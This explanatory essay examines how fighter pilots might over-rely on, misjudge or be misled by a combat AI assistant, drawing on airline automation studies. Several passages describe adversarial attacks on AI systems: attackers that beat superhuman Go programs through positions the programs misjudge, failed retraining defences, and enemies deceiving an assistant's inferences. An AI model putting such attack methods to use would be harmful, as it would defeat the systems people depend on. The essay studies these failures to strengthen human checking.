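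Watching what people do in a simulation avoids some of the problems of a survey. Researchers published by the Australian Army Research Centre put participants in realistic simulations where they had to make moral decisions about using lethal force, with an AI system supplying data. They found that people may not take such data into account at all. Ignoring the data could easily look like aversion in the results, but someone who never considers advice has not rejected it. Explaining the AI's reasoning might help a person who distrusts it, but it would not help someone who pays no attention to the data.

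### Faster plans and wrong ones

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested which kind of advice does most harm when it is wrong. Eighteen people matched friendly units with enemy targets, using automation that was right either 80% or 60% of the time. Some versions only organised the relevant information, while others listed possible engagements or recommended the best one.

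When the automation was right, people decided faster than by hand. At 80% reliability, its mistakes hurt their accuracy more when it advised them what to do than when it only organised information. At 60%, both kinds of automation did harm. This was a small laboratory study of a military task, so it is weak evidence about trained officers, but its results are consistent with the icing experiment, in which wrong commands did more damage than wrong status reports. It also suggests that mistakes can be harder to catch when the automation is more reliable.

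The US Air Force's 2025 battle-management experiments tested software that proposed plans to battle managers. The service compared the speed and quality of the software's plans with those of plans made by people working without it. This comparison helps establish whether the software is worth consulting, but it does not measure how people use its advice. Even if 95 plans out of 100 are sound, a study would still need to measure whether battle managers reject the other five.

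A quality score also depends on the judges, because whether a plan is tactically sound is partly a matter of opinion. The judges should therefore be independent of the companies that made the software and should not know which plans came from a machine.

### An aid that is usually right

The scores in the F-16 simulator were right for only about half of the sites over the four missions. The rescue drones' flight paths were poor half of the time, and about half of the advice to the West Point cadets was wrong. Researchers choose such high error rates so that each participant meets plenty of errors in a short session. But laboratory work on complacency suggests that people watch an aid less when it performs steadily. Participants who often received bad advice may have been much more alert than a squadron would be after six months with an assistant that was right 95% of the time.

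If that assistant were 95% accurate, a pilot testing it would need about 100 recommendations to see five wrong ones. At the rate of suggestions in the drone experiment, that would take more than two and a half hours. Recommendations would come faster in a real fight, but the pilot would have less time to check each one.

There is even less evidence on omission errors. The cadets could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so Kahn and colleagues could not observe what happens when an aid gives no advice. The F-16 simulator came closer, since a wrongly low score could lead someone to dismiss a real air-defence site as a decoy. But the site still appeared on the tablet, and the participant had to decide what to do about it. If an assistant does not show a threat at all, the pilot has to find it on the radar, on another warning system or through a wingman, with no prompt to look.

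An air force could test this by having the assistant leave out one threat during an otherwise normal simulator mission, and comparing the pilots with others who had no assistant. A group as small as the 14 pilots in the F-16 study would give a very imprecise answer. If four of the 14 missed the threat, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 58%. Repeating the test with the same pilots on the same day would not help much, because after the first missing threat they would be searching for the next one. Spreading the failures over months of routine simulator training would be better, because many pilots could then each meet one when they had stopped expecting it.

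## Which conditions of airline flying are missing in air combat?

In April 2000, two majors at the US Air Force's staff college applied airline research to military aircraft. Olson reviewed the risks of cockpit automation in general, and Spencer looked for a way to warn pilots about mode confusion. Both wrote for Air Mobility Command, which flies the service's transports and tankers. A military transport operates in much the same conditions as an airliner, so they could use the airline findings with some confidence, but a fighter in combat operates in different conditions.

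### The short step to military transports

Spencer's example was the C-32A, the Air Force's version of the Boeing 757. He had learned to fly the 757 at a commercial airline's training centre, and the C-32A has the same flight level change mode that took an airline crew below their crossing altitude in 2007. A transport has two pilots, who deal with civilian air traffic controllers and can usually fly level while they sort out a problem. Olson expected Air Mobility Command to need more automation largely because its aircraft would have to share crowded airspace with airliners.

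Spencer proposed adding spoken warnings to the mode annunciator. If the autopilot stopped holding its altitude without a command from the pilot, a voice from the direction of the altimeter would say "Check Altitude" every five seconds. If the aircraft reached the point where it should begin to level off and the autopilot did not change modes, the voice would say "Altitude Capture". He did not test these warnings, but they are feasible because the designers know which mode should come next and can program an alert for when the autopilot fails to enter it.

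He also thought that mode research applied even more to complex single-seat aircraft, which have no second person to catch a mistake. That is a sensible guess, but he had no data from such aircraft, and air combat also differs from airline flying in other ways.

### Fewer independent checks

An airline pilot who doubts the automation can usually check an instrument that does not depend on it. Fighter pilots once had something similar. The defence writer Robbin Laird quotes a former F-16 pilot who had radar on one display, targeting data on another and perhaps a datalink picture on a third, and had to combine them in his head. This was hard work, but he had reason to be suspicious when an aircraft appeared on one display but not another.

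*F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018) explains how software in the F-35 combines data. Radar, infrared cameras, receivers that detect enemy radar, and other aircraft all send measurements to a fusion program. The program determines whether each measurement belongs to an object it is already tracking, then updates its estimate of that object's position, speed and identity. About once a second, it identifies what information is still missing about each object, and another program directs the sensors to collect it. The system is meant to show the pilot each object only once.

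Fusion makes the aircraft harder to fool in one respect, because an enemy who jams the radar still has to deal with the infrared cameras. But it also hides conflicts between the sensors, which are a useful warning sign, because the software resolves them before the pilot sees them. Pilots can get some of this information back. According to SLDinfo's *The F-35 Combat Systems Fusion “Engine”*, engineers added a control that lets through only one sensor's track, so that test pilots could verify the sensors individually. A pilot in combat would need time and a reason to use it.

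Losing the second pilot may matter less than Spencer feared. Olson cites research in which the second crew member caught relatively few errors, because both pilots had a similar understanding of the automation and the situation. People outside the cockpit may be more useful. Spencer describes a NASA study of 500 incident reports in which air traffic controllers detected half of the altitude deviations in glass-cockpit aircraft.

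A wingman or an air battle manager could do the same for a fighter pilot, but only with separate information. F-35s send one another tracks and identification data, so a wingman might confirm an identification that came from the pilot's own aircraft. Aviation Today (2018) explains that F-35s can benefit from having the raw data from each other's sensors instead of conclusions already drawn from it. Each aircraft can then interpret the data for itself, although two copies of the same software are likely to make the same mistake.

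### No safe way to wait

Most of the A330 and A340 crews who lost their airspeed readings did well by holding a normal cruise attitude until the probes cleared. A fighter pilot within range of an enemy missile cannot rely on straight and level flight, which makes the aircraft an easier target. Turning away may be safer, but the pilot loses speed or height and may lose the chance to shoot.

*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes a simulator used to train software to fight beyond visual range. It attributes the difficulty of this kind of combat to incomplete information, limited weapons, the need to manage the aircraft's energy, and decisions whose results come much later. All of these put a pilot who waits at a disadvantage, and some make it hard to know afterwards whether waiting was a mistake.

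Some decisions still have a default action. A pilot who doubts that a target is hostile can hold fire, which protects a friendly or civilian aircraft but gives a real enemy more time to attack. Ignoring doubtful advice therefore also carries risk, so an air force cannot simply tell its pilots to disregard the assistant whenever they are unsure.

Fighter pilots also have fewer long quiet periods, but this difference probably matters least. The 1993 engine-monitor experiment linked complacency to competing tasks, which are common in combat, although people often associate it with boredom in cruise. A single fight may be too short for a pilot to lose the habit of checking an assistant, but the pilot could already have lost it over months of routine flights.

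A busy pilot might also stop using the assistant. Spencer cites a NASA study in which pilots used less automation when air traffic control gave them more instructions and less time to carry them out, possibly because flying by hand was quicker. Fighter pilots might likewise ignore an assistant in the most intense part of a fight, which is when its designers most want it to help.

### An enemy who chooses when the aid fails

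Airline automation fails because of ice, worn parts, bad data or a designer's oversight. These causes do not respond to what the crew is doing, so last year's failure rate is a reasonable guide to next year's. In air combat, an enemy can look for situations in which an AI assistant gives bad advice, and then create them when bad advice would do the most damage.

Such weaknesses can be large even in an otherwise excellent system. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any person. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though it did not play Go well. It led KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged, typically ones where a group of stones formed a ring. The method also worked on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts could use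 it to beat them without a computer's help.

The weakness was hard to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training, and the new version defended well against the original attacker. But the researchers trained another attacker that won 91% of games with a different trick, and training it took only 6% as much computing power as training KataGo. They then trained a program over nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. The final defender could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but a newly trained attacker won 81% of games against it. The third defence, a different type of neural network, did not help either.

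These attackers could practise against a copy of their opponent as often as they liked, which an enemy air force normally could not do. An enemy would have to capture or steal an assistant, or hope that a trick developed against its own software would also work on someone else's, as it did in Go. In other ways Go is easier to defend, because it has no sensors to jam and an opponent can make only legal moves.

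An enemy may not need to interfere with the sensors. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) describes simulations in which an adversary watched a group of agents and used an algorithm to infer which one was most important. The adversary always found and attacked the right agent when the group behaved normally, but picked a decoy when the group behaved deceptively. Its sensors could have been working perfectly, because the mistake was in what it inferred from the agents' behaviour.

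An invented example shows how deception should change a pilot's reasoning. Suppose that a pilot has to decide whether an aircraft is hostile, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. The assistant is right 95% of the time, and the pilot's own check is right 85% of the time. By the formula for disagreements used earlier for the failed engine, when the two disagree the assistant is right in

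(0.95 × 0.15) / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05) ≈ 77%

of cases, so the pilot should follow it.

Now suppose that the enemy deceives the assistant in 20% of engagements, reducing its accuracy in those to 40%, and that the pilot's check is unaffected. The assistant's overall accuracy falls to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%, and it is now right in only

(0.84 × 0.15) / (0.84 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.16) ≈ 48%

of disagreements. The pilot should slightly prefer their own judgement.

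The assistant does so badly in disagreements because deception causes many of them. The pilot and the assistant disagree in 18.5% of engagements without deception and in 57% of those with it. Deception is therefore present in about 44% of disagreements, though it occurs in only 20% of all engagements. When the two disagree and the enemy is deceiving the assistant, the assistant is right only about one time in ten. A disagreement is now a sign of deception, whereas before it more likely meant that the pilot had made a mistake.

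A pilot would be right 84% of the time by always following the assistant and 85% of the time by always following their own check. A pilot who knew which engagements involved deception could rely on their own check in those, follow the assistant in the rest, and be right 93% of the time. Making the assistant perfect in engagements without deception would raise its overall accuracy only to 88%. With these numbers, a reliable warning of deception would help the pilot more than eliminating all of the assistant's ordinary mistakes.

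The example assumes that the enemy's deception cannot affect the pilot's check, which is most plausible when the pilot can see the other aircraft. At long range, the pilot and the assistant may depend on the same sensors. If the deception reduces both to 40% accuracy, the result depends on whether they make mistakes independently or the same trick always leads them to the same answer.

| What the enemy does | How often pilot and assistant disagree | Assistant right when they disagree | Both wrong when they agree |
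|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 18.5% | 77% | 1% |
| Deceives only the assistant, in 20% of engagements | 26% | 48% | 3% |
| Deceives both, and they err independently | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Deceives both, and they always give the same answer | 15% | 77% | 15% |

In the last case, the pilot and the assistant never disagree while the enemy is deceiving them, so a disagreement shows that there is no deception. But when they agree, they are wrong 15% of the time instead of 1%. The pilot would have little reason to suspect this, since the two disagree less often than they did with no deception.

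An enemy can also respond to how often pilots check. The earlier calculation of the best interval between checks assumed that checking has no effect on how often failures occur. But suppose that each attempt at deception costs the enemy k, perhaps because it might reveal a secret technique, and gains G if the pilot does not check. If pilots check a share s of the recommendations, and a check always exposes the trick, deception is worth trying whenever

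(1 − s) × G > k.

If G is five times k, pilots would have to check more than 80% of recommendations to make deception unprofitable. They probably won't have time for that, but they can at least avoid a predictable pattern, such as never checking the assistant's low-priority advice.

The enemy may benefit even in engagements where it deceives no one. If pilots become so suspicious that they always overrule the assistant, their accuracy in those engagements falls from 95% to 85%.

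### Modes without a manual

A combat AI assistant could have three levels of authority. It might only advise, act unless the pilot vetoes the action, or act without asking. These levels are modes, because the same recommendation can have different effects at different levels. If the assistant recommends a left turn and the pilot does not respond, the aircraft flies straight on at the advice level but turns at the veto level.

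Mode confusion is therefore still possible, and a pilot who thinks the assistant is only advising may be surprised when the aircraft turns. Airline research is useful here. Under Degani's test, the display would be inadequate if the recommendation looked the same at both levels and nothing else showed which was active. Designers can also limit what changes the level, and instructors can teach pilots what each level does.

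The assistant's behaviour within a level is harder to deal with. Many airline pilots did not know what their autopilot would do, but Boeing or Airbus did, so researchers could mark the pilots' answers right or wrong. If an assistant has learned its tactics through training, nobody has a complete list of what it will recommend in each situation. Spencer's spoken warnings would not work for such an assistant, because they depend on a rule about what should happen next.

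An assistant's behaviour may also change between flights. Lockheed Martin (2026) tested an AI model in an F-35. The model helps identify the sources of radar and other signals, and shows its own identification on the pilot's display. Engineers labelled new signal sources, retrained the model within minutes to recognise them, and loaded the new version for the next flight. The company's announcement does not give error rates. Such quick updates would be very useful against an enemy who introduces a new radar, but they would leave pilots with little experience of the version they are flying. Airline pilots had trouble with three slightly different versions of the same flight management software.

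Experiments with small drones suggest how an update could go wrong. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drones that learned through repeated practice to chase other drones. They sometimes failed or crashed when their opponents flew erratically or hovered. Drones that trained only against the latest version of an opponent also tended to lose the ability to counter earlier strategies. If a combat AI assistant had this problem, an update that prepared it for a new threat could make it worse against an old one, and its pilots would have no reason to expect that.

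It is also hard to predict how a learned system will perform against a new opponent. In the real-world drone races in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), one system did well against opponents it had not faced in training, while another consistently lost. But the weaker system's odd flying often put the better one into situations outside its training, so even a weak opponent could cause trouble, as in Go.

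Learned systems can work outside the simulator. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a small aircraft trained in simulation flew through a stationary virtual target in five of its six real attempts. Moving targets were harder, partly because they were difficult to keep in view. When an attempt failed, the cause could have been either the aircraft's control or its perception of the target. A fighter pilot who received strange advice would have similar trouble identifying the cause, and much less time to do it.

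These drones flew themselves and did not advise anyone, so their failure rates cannot predict those of a combat AI assistant. But they show that good results against familiar opponents are weak evidence of how a system will perform against unfamiliar ones. An air force could partly make up for the missing manual by telling pilots which conditions it had tested, and by running every update through old scenarios to see where the advice had changed.

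### Where fighter pilots have the advantage

Fighter pilots have some advantages over airline crews. Air forces select them carefully, although this is probably the weakest advantage, since the airline pilots who followed the false fire warning were also experienced professionals. More flying also doesn't steadily make pilots better at noticing automation errors. Olson reports a simulator study in which pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their aircraft were the least likely to notice an automated system behaving wrongly. He suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but did not yet have enough experience to replace it. A fighter pilot who flew 200 hours a year would spend more than four years in that range.

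Frequent simulation is a stronger advantage. Olson complained that simulator time was too scarce and expensive to show transport crews all the limits of their automation, so crews often had to learn them on ordinary flights. Fighter pilots spend much of peacetime practising for combat, and their instructors can include bad advice and deception in the exercises. Selmonaj and Schneider (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, connected learned combat agents to a widely used defence simulator so that people can fly against them. A squadron could use such opponents to practise far more fights than it could stage with real aircraft.

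This training is limited because pilots mostly practise against tricks that their own side has thought of. Similarly, new attacks still beat the Go programs that had trained against known ones. But people may be better at applying what they have learned to new variations. Tseng and colleagues found that variations on the ring attack kept defeating the retrained programs, while human players would find all of them about equally easy to defend against. A pilot who has learned to recognise one kind of decoy might therefore also recognise a variation that fools the assistant. This is a good reason to let pilots practise identifying aircraft without the assistant, so that their own check remains useful.

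Fighter pilots also discuss their practice fights in detail afterwards, and Lemons and colleagues note that the F-35 can record its main cockpit display for this purpose. Airline crews get much less feedback. In the audit of normal airline flights that Spencer describes, crews left 53% of their errors uncorrected, and they might never find out about the harmless ones. A debriefing could show a fighter pilot that the assistant had misidentified an aircraft, even if the mistake did no harm.

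Instructors would also need records of where the pilot looked and what the sensors measured before the software combined their data, because a recording of the display shows neither. Debriefing works best in exercises, because the organisers know which aircraft were hostile. After a real long-range fight, the target's identity may remain uncertain, so the pilot may never learn whether the assistant was right.
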